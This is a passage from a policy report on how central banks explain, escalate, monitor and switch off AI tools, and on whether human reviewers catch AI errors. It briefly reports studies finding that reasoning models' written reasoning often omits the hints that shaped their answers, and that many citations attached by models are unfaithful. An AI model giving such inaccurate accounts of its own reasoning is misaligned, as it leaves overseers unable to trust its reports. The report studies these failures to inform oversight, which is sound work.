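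The central bank could deal with this in the file rather than the letter. The supervisor would record the score, when she saw it, and whether her proposal would be the same without it. The last entry would be partly guesswork, but the first two are facts that an auditor could use. If proposals made after a high score were consistently tougher than proposals for similar banks without a high score, the score would be influencing the proposals in a way that the written reasons leave out.

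### How Shapley values divide up a forecast

For predictive models, the most common explanation tools estimate how much each input contributed to an output. One of these, SHAP, uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that SHAP and similar measures of feature importance were the most widely used methods among financial firms surveyed in the UK.

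A model might forecast inflation from two inputs, wages and energy prices. Its baseline forecast is 2.0% without current information on either. The forecast is 2.3% with wages only, 2.1% with energy prices only, and 2.6% with both. The two inputs together add 0.6 percentage points, and the question is how to divide that increase between them.

The difficulty is that the answer depends on which input comes first. Shapley's solution is to try every order and take the average.

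| Order | Wages add | Energy adds |
|---|---|---|
| Wages first, then energy | 2.3 − 2.0 = 0.3 | 2.6 − 2.3 = 0.3 |
| Energy first, then wages | 2.6 − 2.1 = 0.5 | 2.1 − 2.0 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Wages therefore contribute 0.4 points and energy 0.2. On their own, wages would add 0.3 points and energy 0.1, for a total of 0.4. The other 0.2 points arise because high wages and high energy prices reinforce each other in the model, and the method splits this extra effect equally between them.

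With n inputs, the contribution of input i is:

φ(i) = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here S is any group of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the forecast when the model has only those inputs. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. A model with 60 indicators, like the ECB's, has 2^60 possible groups of inputs, more than a billion billion, so software relies on sampling or on shortcuts that suit particular kinds of model.

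The contributions always add up to the difference between the baseline and the forecast, so an analyst can see at once if a single odd figure accounts for most of a change. If energy suddenly contributes two points, for example, she can check whether someone entered the price in the wrong unit. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also cite a workflow by Buckmann and Joseph (2023) that makes machine-learning forecasts interpretable and shows economically meaningful non-linear effects.

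### What the 0.4 points do not establish

The contributions depend on the baseline. A baseline that already included today's wages would be 2.3%. Wages would then contribute nothing and energy would contribute 0.3 points, but the forecast would still be 2.6%. Both baselines are valid, but a committee that sees only the chart may not know which one the analyst chose.

Correlated inputs cause a deeper problem. Suppose the economists add a second wage series that carries exactly the same information as the first, so that either one is enough to produce the forecasts above. The model still forecasts 2.6%. There are now six possible orders instead of two, and averaging over them gives each wage series about 0.18 points and energy about 0.23, up from 0.20. Each wage series now looks less important than energy, although neither the economy nor the forecast has changed. Many economic series overlap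 in this way.

There is also no neutral way to leave out one of two related inputs. Software can replace it with typical values regardless of the other inputs, but then it may test the model on combinations that never occur, such as very expensive oil and very cheap petrol. Or it can use values that fit the remaining inputs, but then it may assign a contribution to an input that the model does not use, because that input helps to predict one that the model does use.

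Above all, the 0.4 points describe the model, not the economy. Inflation would not necessarily be 0.4 points lower if wages had not risen. An earlier jump in energy prices may have led workers to demand higher pay, in which case energy prices caused part of the wage contribution. A committee that reads the chart as "wages are driving inflation" may see more need to cool the labour market than the evidence supports. The contributions would also still add up if the forecast were badly wrong.

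Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe two alternatives to SHAP. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) slightly changes the inputs for one case and fits a simpler model to the results. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have altered the output, for example, "Harbour would have received a medium rating if its arrears had been 3% instead of 5%." This is probably the most useful form for a bank, and it is close to what the CJEU said might be enough. But there may be several such changes, and publishing them could help banks meet the threshold without becoming safer.

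All of these techniques can produce explanations that do not match what the model did, or that change drastically after a small change in the data. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also note that no universally accepted measure exists of whether an explanation is correct. If SHAP and LIME identify different main drivers, an analyst cannot use next month's inflation figure to check which was right, as she could with two forecasts.

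A central bank can avoid some of this by choosing a model that people can follow directly, such as a single decision tree, where a reader can trace each split from top to bottom. Tracing splits doesn't work for the ECB's forest, which has 500 trees. Central banks are also trying to improve the tools. In August 2025, the BIS's Innovation Hub launched Project Noor with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Innovation Hub launches Project Noor to explain AI models* (2025), the project is building prototypes that explain the models used by banks and other financial firms.

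### From 175 parameters to 405 billion

Generative AI makes explanation much harder. *TRUSTED AI* (Benford, 2024) compares the Bank of England's core forecasting model, which has 175 parameters, with the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion. Parameters are the internal numbers that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs.

Forecasting used to be less transparent than the comparison suggests. The Bank ran its core model alongside about 50 supporting models, and staff judgement also shapes an official forecast, so reading 175 numbers would not have explained it. But a parameter in the core model at least had an economic meaning, such as how quickly firms adjust their prices, while a parameter in a language model usually has no such meaning.

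Because a language model chooses each word partly at random, an explanation of one summary may not apply to a later one. Researchers have begun to trace the steps inside these models, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite work that partly reconstructs how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from a prompt to an answer. No supervisor could use that method on a 400-page set of board papers today. In practice, supervisors get either a list of sources or the model's own account of its reasoning.

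### Do citations and stated reasons tell the truth?

A citation can fail because the source does not support the statement, or because the model did not rely on the source even though it supports the statement. Wu and colleagues (2025) studied the first problem in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* and found that about 30% of the statements GPT-4o made with web search lacked support in the sources it cited. A central bank's tool that searches a fixed set of documents has an easier task than one that searches the web for medical advice, and newer models may do better, but the result is still a good reason to check the cited sources.

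Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) studied the second problem in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They called a citation unfaithful if the model in effect settled on a statement first and then attached a document that happened to match it. Up to 57% of the citations in their experiments were unfaithful.

For Ines, the first problem is much worse. If page 212 states that the board sent the lending proposal back, she can rely on that page, whatever happened inside the model. Unfaithful citations matter more when she wants to know why the summary emphasizes some points over others, because the links would then mislead her about what shaped it.

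A model's stated reasoning is less reliable evidence. Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these can look like a record of the model's thinking. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and multiple-choice questions with hints are unlike most office work, so these percentages do not apply directly to a central bank's current tools.

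The same thing could easily happen in supervision, though. A supervisor who types "Explain why Harbour's controls are weak" has given the model a hint. It may produce a well-organised list of weaknesses that doesn't mention that her wording supplied the conclusion. She could test this by asking the opposite question, "Explain why Harbour's controls are strong", and comparing the two answers. If they are equally persuasive, she can't learn much about Harbour from either.

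The same caution applies to the justifications that the Bundesbank's MILA gives for its labels. Each is an argument for the label, and even a convincing one may not describe how MILA produced that label.

In a later speech, Benford describes a more modest solution for important applications. The Bank of England tries to limit outputs to data it trusts, or at least link them to such data, which in some cases means using smaller models. The Bank loses some flexibility, but staff can check the answers without having to understand billions of parameters.

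### Can central banks "only use explicable AI outcomes"?

The BIS group of risk managers from the Americas lists "Only use explicable AI outcomes" among its example controls for generative AI. It places the instruction under reputational risk and does not define "explicable". Depending on the definition, the instruction could prohibit the use of almost all AI outcomes or almost none.

No current method can show how a large language model produced an ordinary answer. If an outcome were explicable only when someone could show this, staff would have to stop using such models for summaries, translation and code. The group cannot have intended this, since it lists the same uses among the benefits of AI for central banks. The group also tells central banks to understand the data used to train a model. This is unrealistic for most commercial language models, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that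 firms may never know how the underlying models were trained.

At the other extreme, an outcome might count as explicable if someone can offer a plausible reason for it. Every outcome would meet this standard, because a language model can give a plausible reason for any answer, including a wrong one.

A workable reading lies between these, and the word "outcomes" supports it. A central bank could use an output if a person can justify it with evidence that does not depend on the model's own account. Ines's summary would pass once she had checked it against the minutes, and code would pass if it met tests that a programmer had designed. A language model's unsupported opinion that Harbour deserves a rating of 3 would fail. This reading also fits a principle the group draws from other frameworks, that decisions made with AI support should be understandable and clear.

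This reading still does not work well for forecasts, because no document can show in March that inflation will be 2.6% in December. Economists can use Shapley values, despite their limits, to explain which inputs mattered to a model, but the main reason to trust its forecast is that earlier ones were accurate.

### The case for tested performance

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues take a different approach from the BIS group, although both papers came from the BIS in the same year. They propose that regulators could allow a complex model that falls short of the usual explainability standards if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The shortfall would have to be limited, and regulators would consider how risky the use is.

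In return, firms would accept safeguards. They would frequently test whether the model gives stable results, monitor its outputs, manage their data more strictly and have people oversee the model. Outside experts might repeat the tests. For uses that could seriously harm a firm or its customers, the firm would have to be ready to stop using the model quickly. If a bank used such a model to calculate its required capital, the regulator could limit it to certain kinds of loan or set a minimum for the result.

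The proposal concerns commercial banks and insurers, but the argument for it applies to central banks too. Rejecting a more accurate model because it is hard to explain can lead to a worse inflation forecast, or to supervisors noticing a troubled bank too late. People can't fully explain their judgments either. An experienced forecaster may sense that a figure is wrong before she can say why, and the reasons she gives later may not be what made her doubt it. Central banks trust her partly because of her record.

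The performance condition is stricter than it looks. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that developers show how much a complex model improves on simpler models across a variety of scenarios, and they acknowledge the view that complex models are not always more accurate. The ECB's inflation model would not qualify as a replacement for the official projections, which predicted inflation a year ahead more accurately. It needs much less justification as one forecast among several, because economists can ignore it.

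Human oversight only partly compensates for missing explanations, because an overseer who cannot tell why a model produced a result has fewer ways to find its mistakes. She can check the inputs, compare the result with other evidence and notice if it is absurd, but she will struggle to spot a wrong result that looks plausible.

Good performance can substitute for an explanation only where outcomes are known often enough to measure it. A tool that flags typing errors in banks' data can be checked within days, and an inflation model within months. A model that predicts bank failures may wait years for a handful of cases, and supervisors may prevent some of the failures it predicted correctly. There is therefore the least evidence on performance for some of the models whose mistakes would do the most harm.

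A model's good record also cannot replace reasons for a decision against a particular bank. Suppose that 5 of 100 banks are unsound, and a model flags all five along with five sound ones. It has classified 95 banks correctly, so it is 95% accurate, but half of the banks it flagged are sound. If Harbour, one of the flagged banks, receives an order and asks why, its managers cannot learn from the accuracy figure what they have done wrong or what they could correct or contest. The flag may be a good reason to inspect Harbour, but the order needs to be based on facts that inspectors found there.

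## When must a case go to someone more senior, and when must a tool be switched off?

Escalating a case means passing one doubtful or weighty output to someone with more authority. If the model flags Harbour in the week that Harbour is trying to raise capital, for example, Ines should not decide alone whether to send inspectors and needs her head of department. If the same model flags forty healthy banks in a week, her head of department can do little, because the problem is in the model and affects every team that uses it. Ines then needs to escalate a fault, which means reporting the tool itself to someone who can repair it or switch it off.

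Either kind of escalation path has to settle five things. The entries below extend the invented rules at Harbour's supervisor.

| | Case | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The papers suggest that Harbour is short of capital | A summary misstates a board's decision |
| Recipient | Ines's head of department | The official who owns the tool, with a copy to the risk function |
| Deadline | The same day | One working day, or one hour if data has leaked |
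| Interim rule | Ines does not write to Harbour about it | Nobody uses a summary without reading the pages behind it |
| Record | The output, Ines's own view, the decision and the reason | The model version, the first known error, and the outputs it may have affected |

The interim rule is easy to forget. Without one, if Ines reports a fault on Monday, the tool keeps producing summaries until its owner reads her message.

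### Which cases should go up?

Low model confidence is the easiest trigger to apply, because software can do it automatically. It works only if the confidence scores match how often the model is right. For example, about 90% of the outputs scored as 90% certain should be correct. This trigger also misses confident mistakes. The false sentence about Harbour's lending limit read as smoothly as the true ones around it.

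Escalating cases where the analyst and the model disagree catches some of these mistakes, provided the analyst forms a view before seeing the model's output. But if analysts have to write a memo to the head of department every time they disagree with the model, they will start to agree with it to avoid the extra work. A central bank can reduce this effect by also escalating a random sample of agreements.

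High stakes and irreversibility are reasons to escalate a case even when the model's confidence is high and the analyst is sure. Staff can correct an internal forecast the next day, but they can't take back a published statement or a letter that has reached a bank. Unusual inputs are also a reason to escalate, because a model has little basis for assessing a bank unlike those in its training data, such as one that has just merged with a payments company. A Federal Reserve Board tool supports this kind of check by predicting a range for the figures each firm should report, which an analyst compares with what the firm submitted. The tool's public entry doesn't specify how far outside the range a figure must be before the analyst must act.

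Even a few triggers can send many cases to someone more senior. If five triggers each apply independently to 5% of cases, about 23% of cases will be escalated (1 − 0.95^5). No head of department can study almost a quarter of her staff's work, so she will skim it. Escalation also works better if the recipient has different information as well as a higher rank. The head of department who signed the false letter about Harbour had plenty of authority but had read only what her staff had read.

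### 1,000 reports a week

Suppose a central bank receives 1,000 reports from banks each week, and 10 of them contain a serious problem. A tool catches 80% of those 10 and wrongly flags 8% of the other 990.

- Real problems flagged: 10 × 0.80 = 8
- False flags: 990 × 0.08 = 79
- Total for review: about 87
- Time at 20 minutes each: about 29 hours

Fewer than one flag in ten is correct, even though the tool is fairly good, because sound reports far outnumber bad ones. If the share of sound reports wrongly flagged rises to 15%, reviewers must check about 157 reports, which takes 52 hours, and only one flag in twenty is correct.

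A team with 30 hours to spare could handle the original load. At 52 hours, it either falls another 22 hours behind every week or spends less than 12 minutes on each report. Hurrying may do more harm, because a manager can see a backlog but can't see that a review was rushed.

Most such tools produce a score, and the central bank chooses the score at which a report goes to a reviewer. The middle setting in this table repeats the example, and the others are invented.

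| Setting | Problems caught | Sound reports flagged | Reports to review | Hours | Problems missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 60% | 3% | 36 | 12 | 4 |
| Middle threshold | 80% | 8% | 87 | 29 | 2 |
| Low threshold | 95% | 25% | 257 | 86 | 0.5 |
| Read everything | 100% | 100% | 1,000 | 333 | 0, if reviewers never slip |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one adds about 9 hours of work for each extra problem found. Moving from the middle to the low one adds about 38 hours, and reading everything adds nearly 500 hours for each problem the low threshold would have missed. A bank should keep lowering the threshold as long as missing one more problem would be worse than spending the hours needed to find it.

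A central bank would surely put 38 hours of work into finding a serious problem at a bank. If it stays at the middle threshold, it probably has only enough reviewers for 87 reports. That may be unavoidable, but it means choosing to miss two serious problems a week, so a senior manager should make that choice knowingly. A technician who adjusts the score to clear a backlog would be making the same choice without anyone noticing.

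### Faults that are easy and hard to see

The weekly number of flags is a rough check for faults. If the tool is working normally and the reports are independent, the count should fall between about 70 and 104 in 19 weeks out of 20. A week with 157 flags therefore needs investigating, even before anyone knows which flags are false.

The same count is nearly useless for spotting missed problems. If the catch rate drops from 80% to 50%, the tool flags about 84 reports a week instead of 87.

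The central bank could find this fault by running 50 old reports with known serious problems through the tool every month. A healthy tool would catch 40 on average. If the bank suspends the tool when it catches fewer than 34, a healthy tool would fail by chance about once in 70 months. A tool whose catch rate had dropped to 50% would fail almost every time. A tool at 70% would fail in only about one month in three, so a slow decline could continue for some time. The bank would find it sooner if it used more reports in each test.

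Developers must not have access to the test reports, because a tool trained on them may pass the test only because its training included the answers. The White House rules that the Federal Reserve Board follows tell agencies to check that suppliers do not rely on the test data to train their systems, according to the OMB.

Changed data can cause another kind of fault, which a test on old reports won't reveal. If banks switch to a new reporting form in January, the tool may fail on every new report and still pass that test. The BIS group of risk managers from the Americas therefore wants the department that runs a model to watch for data drift, a change in the statistical pattern of the inputs that can make the model less accurate. Drift is a reason to test the model, but it doesn't prove there is a fault, because a good model may cope with changes such as a rise in interest rates that alters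 every bank's figures.

One confirmed leak is enough to stop a tool, however accurate the tool is. Stopping it is not sufficient, because the supplier may have stored the text that staff typed in and used it to train the next version. Somebody also has to notice the leak, and a rule to suspend the tool within an hour does little good if the central bank learns of the leak a month later. *The Board Needs a More Robust Insider Risk Management Program* (2026), a report by the Federal Reserve Board's Office of Inspector General, concluded that the Board did not proactively or effectively manage insider risks to its information, although the finding isn't about AI.

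### When the supplier changes the model

A supplier may replace the model behind a tool without changing the tool's name, price or screen. The BIS group advises central banks to review suppliers' terms periodically, but a review will not reveal a new model if the terms have not changed.

A contract can require advance notice of changes, or let the central bank stay on a fixed version for some months. The central bank can also test for changes itself. Ines's department could keep twenty sets of board papers that its staff have read in full and run them through the tool each week. It should compare the number of errors rather than the wording, because the wording will vary anyway. The OMB accepts this kind of testing, where an agency queries the service and observes the outputs, when the agency cannot see the supplier's code or data. It also accepts sending test data to the supplier, but that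 would rarely suit a supervisor whose test data is a bank's confidential papers.

Some updates should go back to the approving committee, but not all. One workable rule is to rerun the tests from the original approval whenever the model changes. If the tool passes, its owner records the new version and keeps the tool in use. If it fails, the owner suspends it and the committee decides what happens next. Access to more sensitive data would go to the committee whatever the test results, as a new purpose does.

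This rule matters more when more people use the same model. According to Bloomberg Government's *Fed Moves to System-Wide Deployment of AI, Governor Waller Says* (2026), the Federal Reserve is moving towards deploying AI across its Washington headquarters and regional banks, with shared standards and infrastructure. One team can then test a new version for the whole system, but any fault it misses will reach every user. In central banks with decentralised projects, a department that finds a fault may not know who else uses the model. Araujo and colleagues warn that such projects can make it harder to coordinate and to limit risks.

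### Who may switch a tool off?

Under the BIS group's proposal, the second of the three lines of defence, which reports to the AI committee, develops monitoring. Automated checks run continuously to detect drift, falling performance and bias. An incident policy covers investigation, mitigation and reporting. Staff analyse the root cause of each compliance breach or performance problem to stop it recurring, and the committee uses incident reports to decide which controls to improve.

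This is a sound list of tasks, but it doesn't set deadlines or an error rate at which a tool must stop, and it doesn't name a person who can stop it. The numbers would be hard to set for seven countries at once, since an error rate that is tolerable for translating newspapers would be too high for summarising capital plans. The lack of a named person matters more, because a bad tool could run for four weeks if staff must report faults to a committee that meets monthly, as the Bank of England's did.

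Someone therefore needs the power to act between meetings. It would make sense to let any team stop using a tool, and to let either the tool's owner or the risk function suspend it for everybody. The risk function needs this power too because the owner's department wants the tool and may have promised savings from it. Turning a tool back on should be harder. The risk function would first want to know what caused the failure, see the tool pass its tests with the failed case added, and confirm that someone had checked the outputs from the faulty period.

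Frequent tests make that last task much smaller. In the example, the tool clears about 913 reports a week without human review, and rereading them would take 304 hours. If the last successful test was a week ago, the central bank has at most those 304 hours of rereading to do. If it was a month ago, the maximum is about 1,300 hours, and managers will be tempted to assume that the fault began recently so that there is less to reread.

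The United States has an explicit but narrow rule for ending the use of an AI tool. The OMB requires agencies to "safely discontinue" a high-impact AI use that does not comply with minimum practices such as testing before deployment and an impact assessment. A drop in accuracy alone might not trigger the rule, because it applies when safeguards are missing. The Federal Reserve Board lists no high-impact uses, so the rule does not apply to any tool in its inventory, including the risk-rating model for community banks.

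The Federal Reserve Board can use technical controls to shut down AI that breaks its policy, but these controls are better suited to stopping an employee from using a forbidden chatbot than to shutting down an approved model that has become less accurate. The Board's published plan sets no accuracy threshold or deadline for shutting AI down, and it does not identify the official who gives the order.

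Other federal bodies are a little more specific. The US Treasury's procedure for systems that do not comply is to suspend access, halt operations, secure the data and then begin repairs. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, the chief AI officer can suspend or terminate uses that fail to meet minimum safeguards, the National Law Review reports, and the chief information officer can do so at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. So an agency can publish its procedure and say who is responsible without endangering security.

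Central banks can also borrow less from the rules for commercial banks than they might expect. US regulators revised their model risk guidance in April 2026 but excluded generative AI and AI agents because the technology is new and changing fast, according to *SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026) by the open-source finance foundation FINOS. The regulators plan to ask for public comments on the subject.

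### What have central banks published?

The best public precedent for case escalation is a 2006 letter in which the Federal Reserve Board introduced SR-SABR, a statistical model of bank risk. The letter set thresholds for putting a state-chartered bank on a Watch List and updated the follow-up procedures for staff. An escalation path for AI flags needs the same structure: a score, a published threshold and a required response. A December 2015 letter added new algorithms for classifying banks by risk and an early-warning model for holding companies, according to Mondaq's *US Federal Reserve Board Issues Supervisory Letter*. Under the later programme, the Board also uses an Outlier List to highlight banks with elevated or new risks, and it applies lighter supervision to banks it identifies as low-risk.

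There is much less public evidence on faults. No central bank appears to have published a detailed report on a failure of its own AI tools, or a decision to suspend one. The Federal Reserve Board's *AI Use Case Inventory* offers only hints. The 2024 edition listed a tool the supervision division used to search companies' earnings calls, but the 2025 edition does not. The Board may have abandoned the tool, merged it with another project or replaced it with a planned tool that sorts earnings calls by topic.

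The inventory's 38 entries for 2025 are numbered from 1 to 56, so 18 numbers are missing. Some may belong to tools that failed and others to ideas that were never built, but the inventory has no column for why a tool disappeared. A short note such as "withdrawn after testing" would reveal no secrets and would be some evidence that the Board's gates can stop a tool.

Audits of related subjects give some reason to doubt how well escalation works in practice. In June 2023, the Federal Reserve Board's inspector general found that roles in the response to cyber incidents at supervised banks were unclear and that the Board had not consistently followed its own guidance, MeriTalk reported. American Banker's *Watchdog warns of failures in Fed and CFPB security programs* covers a later finding that the Board's information security programme was no longer effective. Neither finding concerns AI, but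 they show that a central bank can have a written procedure and staff who are unsure of their part in it. The Federal Reserve Board OIG's *2025–2026 Major Management Challenges for the Board* (2025) also lists the use of AI among the Board's main management challenges.

According to FedScoop, the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs found that clinical staff were using AI chat tools without proper oversight and that the department had limited ability to monitor errors. A similar audit of a central bank's AI tools could test whether staff reported faults and how long the bank took to respond.

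The World Bank's *From data to inference* calls for central banks in developing economies to have inventories that state whether and how each tool influences decisions, along with auditable records and independent review. It warns in particular about flags that lead to extra scrutiny without meaningful human review or a way to challenge errors. These inventories would also need figures on incidents. Without them, an outsider cannot tell whether a central bank that reports no faults has good tools, monitors them poorly or tends not to disclose faults, and a parliament cannot judge whether a tool that stayed in service should have been switched off.

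### When there are only hours to decide

A financial crisis strains both kinds of escalation at once. The BIS group notes that some models struggle with rare or exceptional topics, and a crisis raises many of them. The ECB's inflation model had similar difficulty with the inflation surge.

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 weekly reports now have serious problems instead of 10. If the tool worked as well as before, it would flag 80 of them and 72 sound reports. Reviewing those 152 reports would take about 51 hours, and the tool would miss 20 problems. More than half the flags would be real, so ignoring one would be much riskier than in normal times. But the tool may now catch only 60% of serious problems and flag 30% of sound reports, because every bank's figures look strange. Reviewers would then have to spend 110 hours checking 330 reports, and the tool would still miss 40 serious problems.

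Switching the tool off after such a drop in quality could be a mistake, because reading all 1,000 reports takes 333 hours, which the central bank doesn't have in a week when its supervisors are on the telephone to banks. A better interim rule would let the tool move a bank up the queue but never down. Supervisors would use its flags as tips, but would not treat the absence of a flag as evidence that a bank is safe. They could choose the remaining banks to review by size, dependence on short-term funding, or whether a bank has stopped answering calls.

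Irreversibility also becomes harder to use as a trigger during a bank run. In normal times, cautious staff wait for someone senior before doing anything that cannot be undone, but in a run, waiting until Monday can also do irreversible harm. The escalation path therefore needs a deputy for each recipient, deadlines in hours, and a rule for what happens if nobody answers. For instance, the head of supervision might authorise the duty officer to call a bank and demand figures at once, but not to announce anything to the public.

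In a crisis, officials may also want to waive a safeguard. The OMB allows waivers for high-impact uses if, among other grounds, the safeguard would be an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations. The chief AI officer cannot delegate the decision and must report it within 30 days. Central banks elsewhere could copy this arrangement, preferably with waivers that expire within days, because emergency permissions tend to stay in force after the emergency ends.

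All of this assumes that staff can still work without the tool. The BIS group advises central banks to review their continuity plans for generative AI, and warns that institutions can quickly come to depend on accurate models. A plan to return to manual review is realistic only if enough people still know how to do it. A central bank can check this by switching the tool off for one ordinary day each quarter and counting how many reports its supervisors review.

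## Do human reviewers catch the errors of AI systems?

A central bank can escalate a doubtful output or switch off a faulty tool only after somebody notices the problem. In experiments, human reviewers catch some AI errors and miss many. The share they catch varies so much between tasks that a central bank cannot rely on a figure from elsewhere and would have to test its own staff. Little of the research involves central banks. Two experiments come close, but neither counted how many AI errors people caught.

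### Experiments inside central banks

In *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*, Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 143 staff of the Central Bank of Ireland. Some answered questions about an insurer's report on its finances and governance, and others analysed a large insurance data set. Within each task, the researchers randomly assigned staff either to have access to a tool built on GPT-4o or to work without AI.

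On the document work, staff with AI scored an average of 2.21 out of 4 and took 33 minutes, while staff without it scored 1.89 and took 50 minutes. The graders did not know who had used AI. Part of the higher score may reflect longer answers, because some people without AI replied only "yes" or "no" and lost marks for it. On the data task, staff with AI scored 32.3 out of 40, compared with 36.5 for staff without it, and AI saved no time.

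The data result is more informative about human review. Staff with ordinary spreadsheets got most answers right, so colleagues with similar skills who used GPT-4o should have been able to spot many of their wrong answers, yet they submitted them. The scores do not separate the tool's mistakes from mistakes people made while using it. Participants also chose their task, which drew technical staff to the data, and about a quarter of participants dropped out. The people and documents were about as close to banking supervision as an experiment could get, but GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes with the data.

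In *Efficacy of AI RAG Tools for Complex Information Extraction and Data Annotation* (2025), Botti, Haberkorn and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board measured what a person adds to an AI answer. Three analysts answered questions about the public disclosures of nine large European banks, and the researchers compared 494 answers with those an earlier team had carefully checked.

| How the analysts worked | Agreement with the checked answers | Average time per question |
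|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 52.9% | 4.0 minutes |
| Had to accept the AI's first answer | 58.9% | 0.3 minutes |
| Could ask the AI more or open the documents | 65.9% | 1.2 minutes |

Review therefore reduced the share of wrong answers from about 41% to 34%, leaving roughly five in six uncorrected. Even this reduction may overstate the reviewers' ability to catch errors, because they had seen the same questions at least two weeks earlier. The analyst who knew most about the subject, and least about AI, agreed with the checked answers 72.9% of the time when working alone but only 66.7% when using AI and free to check its output. Three people are far too few to generalise from, as Botti and colleagues acknowledge, but the result is still a good reason for a central bank to compare its best experts' work with and without a tool before assuming that the tool helps them.

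*A Task-Based Approach to Generative AI* (Marsal and Perkowski, 2025) found large gains in quality and efficiency for most participating staff in a field experiment at the National Bank of Slovakia. Such gains are possible even when review is poor, because a tool can improve the average document while its users miss most of its errors.

### Economists and doctors

Central banks employ many economists, who check one another's code and data. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 288 researchers into 103 teams and asked them to reproduce published social-science results and look for coding errors. Teams without AI reproduced 94% of the results and teams assisted by ChatGPT reproduced 91%, but the teams without AI found significantly more major coding errors. Teams that left most of the work to ChatGPT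 reproduced 37%.

This carries over well to a central bank's research department, with two reservations. The experiment shows that AI help may make a checker less thorough, but it does not measure how well people check AI, because the errors were in human work. The tools are also dated, since *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, a working paper by Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, had already reported the experiment in 2025.

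Medical experiments are further from central banking but measure reviewers' behaviour more precisely. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer questions alone, then let them revise their answers after seeing an AI answer with citations. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

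In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians who thought that none of the citations supported the AI kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought that a citation did support it kept their answer in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and convincing citations were not assigned to wrong answers at random, so the questions that had them may have been harder. Ines is nevertheless in a very similar position, because she gets a page reference with every statement about Harbour Bank.

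An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A supervisor is better placed to catch errors than these radiologists were, because she can compare a sentence with the minutes. But if only 2% of a tool's summaries are wrong, rather than 30%, she has more reason to stop checking.

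Other doctors did better in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, which found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of a model's responses. The cardiologists overseeing the model identified most of them, and together they made fewer errors overall. But general cardiologists also counted the hallucinations, so the count may omit ones that such doctors tend to miss.

### Do people and AI together beat either alone?

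To combine experiments like these, researchers express each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results spread:

g = (average with people and AI − average of the comparison group) / standard deviation

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments, most of them with older kinds of AI. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) covered generative AI, using 420 papers, and found the same pattern (g = 0.53 and g = −0.35). If results follow a bell curve, 0.53 means that the average person with AI outperforms about 70% of people without it. The margin of error for −0.35 runs from −0.52 to −0.18, which includes the 2024 value, so the result does not show that the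 shortfall has grown.

If reviewers always knew when to accept the AI's answer and when to reject it, people and AI together would do at least as well as the better of the two alone. They fall short of that, so reviewers must often accept bad answers, reject good ones, or both. A 2026 medical trial described in *AI Consilium* (2026) is consistent with this. AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

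These averages are a poor guide to any one task, because results differed greatly between experiments and only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the new analysis included AI working alone. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the numbers, with only small-scale human checks. An average score gives no special weight to the rare error that could start a bank run. If a central bank has evidence that a reviewer prevents a few disasters, it might reasonably accept slightly worse average results from her.

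Governments seldom ask for such evidence, according to *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021). Green examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. He argued that most research shows people cannot reliably do what these policies expect, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable and shift the blame onto junior staff.

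Green drew on research about automation in many fields and used policing and criminal justice to illustrate the limits of human discretion. Police in London judged face-recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate, while American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, usually with worse results. Bank supervisors have more time and better documents than police officers on the street, and the later experiments support a milder version of Green's claim. In Chanda's experiment, physicians who had been right before receiving wrong advice resisted it in about two-thirds of cases. That rate makes human review useful, but it is too low for review to be the only safeguard.

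Green proposed that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that its form of human oversight works, then publish the evidence and obtain public approval. A central bank could easily add the first requirement to its approval gate. The committee that approved Ines's tool could have asked how many wrong summaries her team caught in a trial. Public approval would be harder for tools that handle confidential bank papers, though a parliamentary committee could see the trial results in private.

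### Why reviewers miss errors

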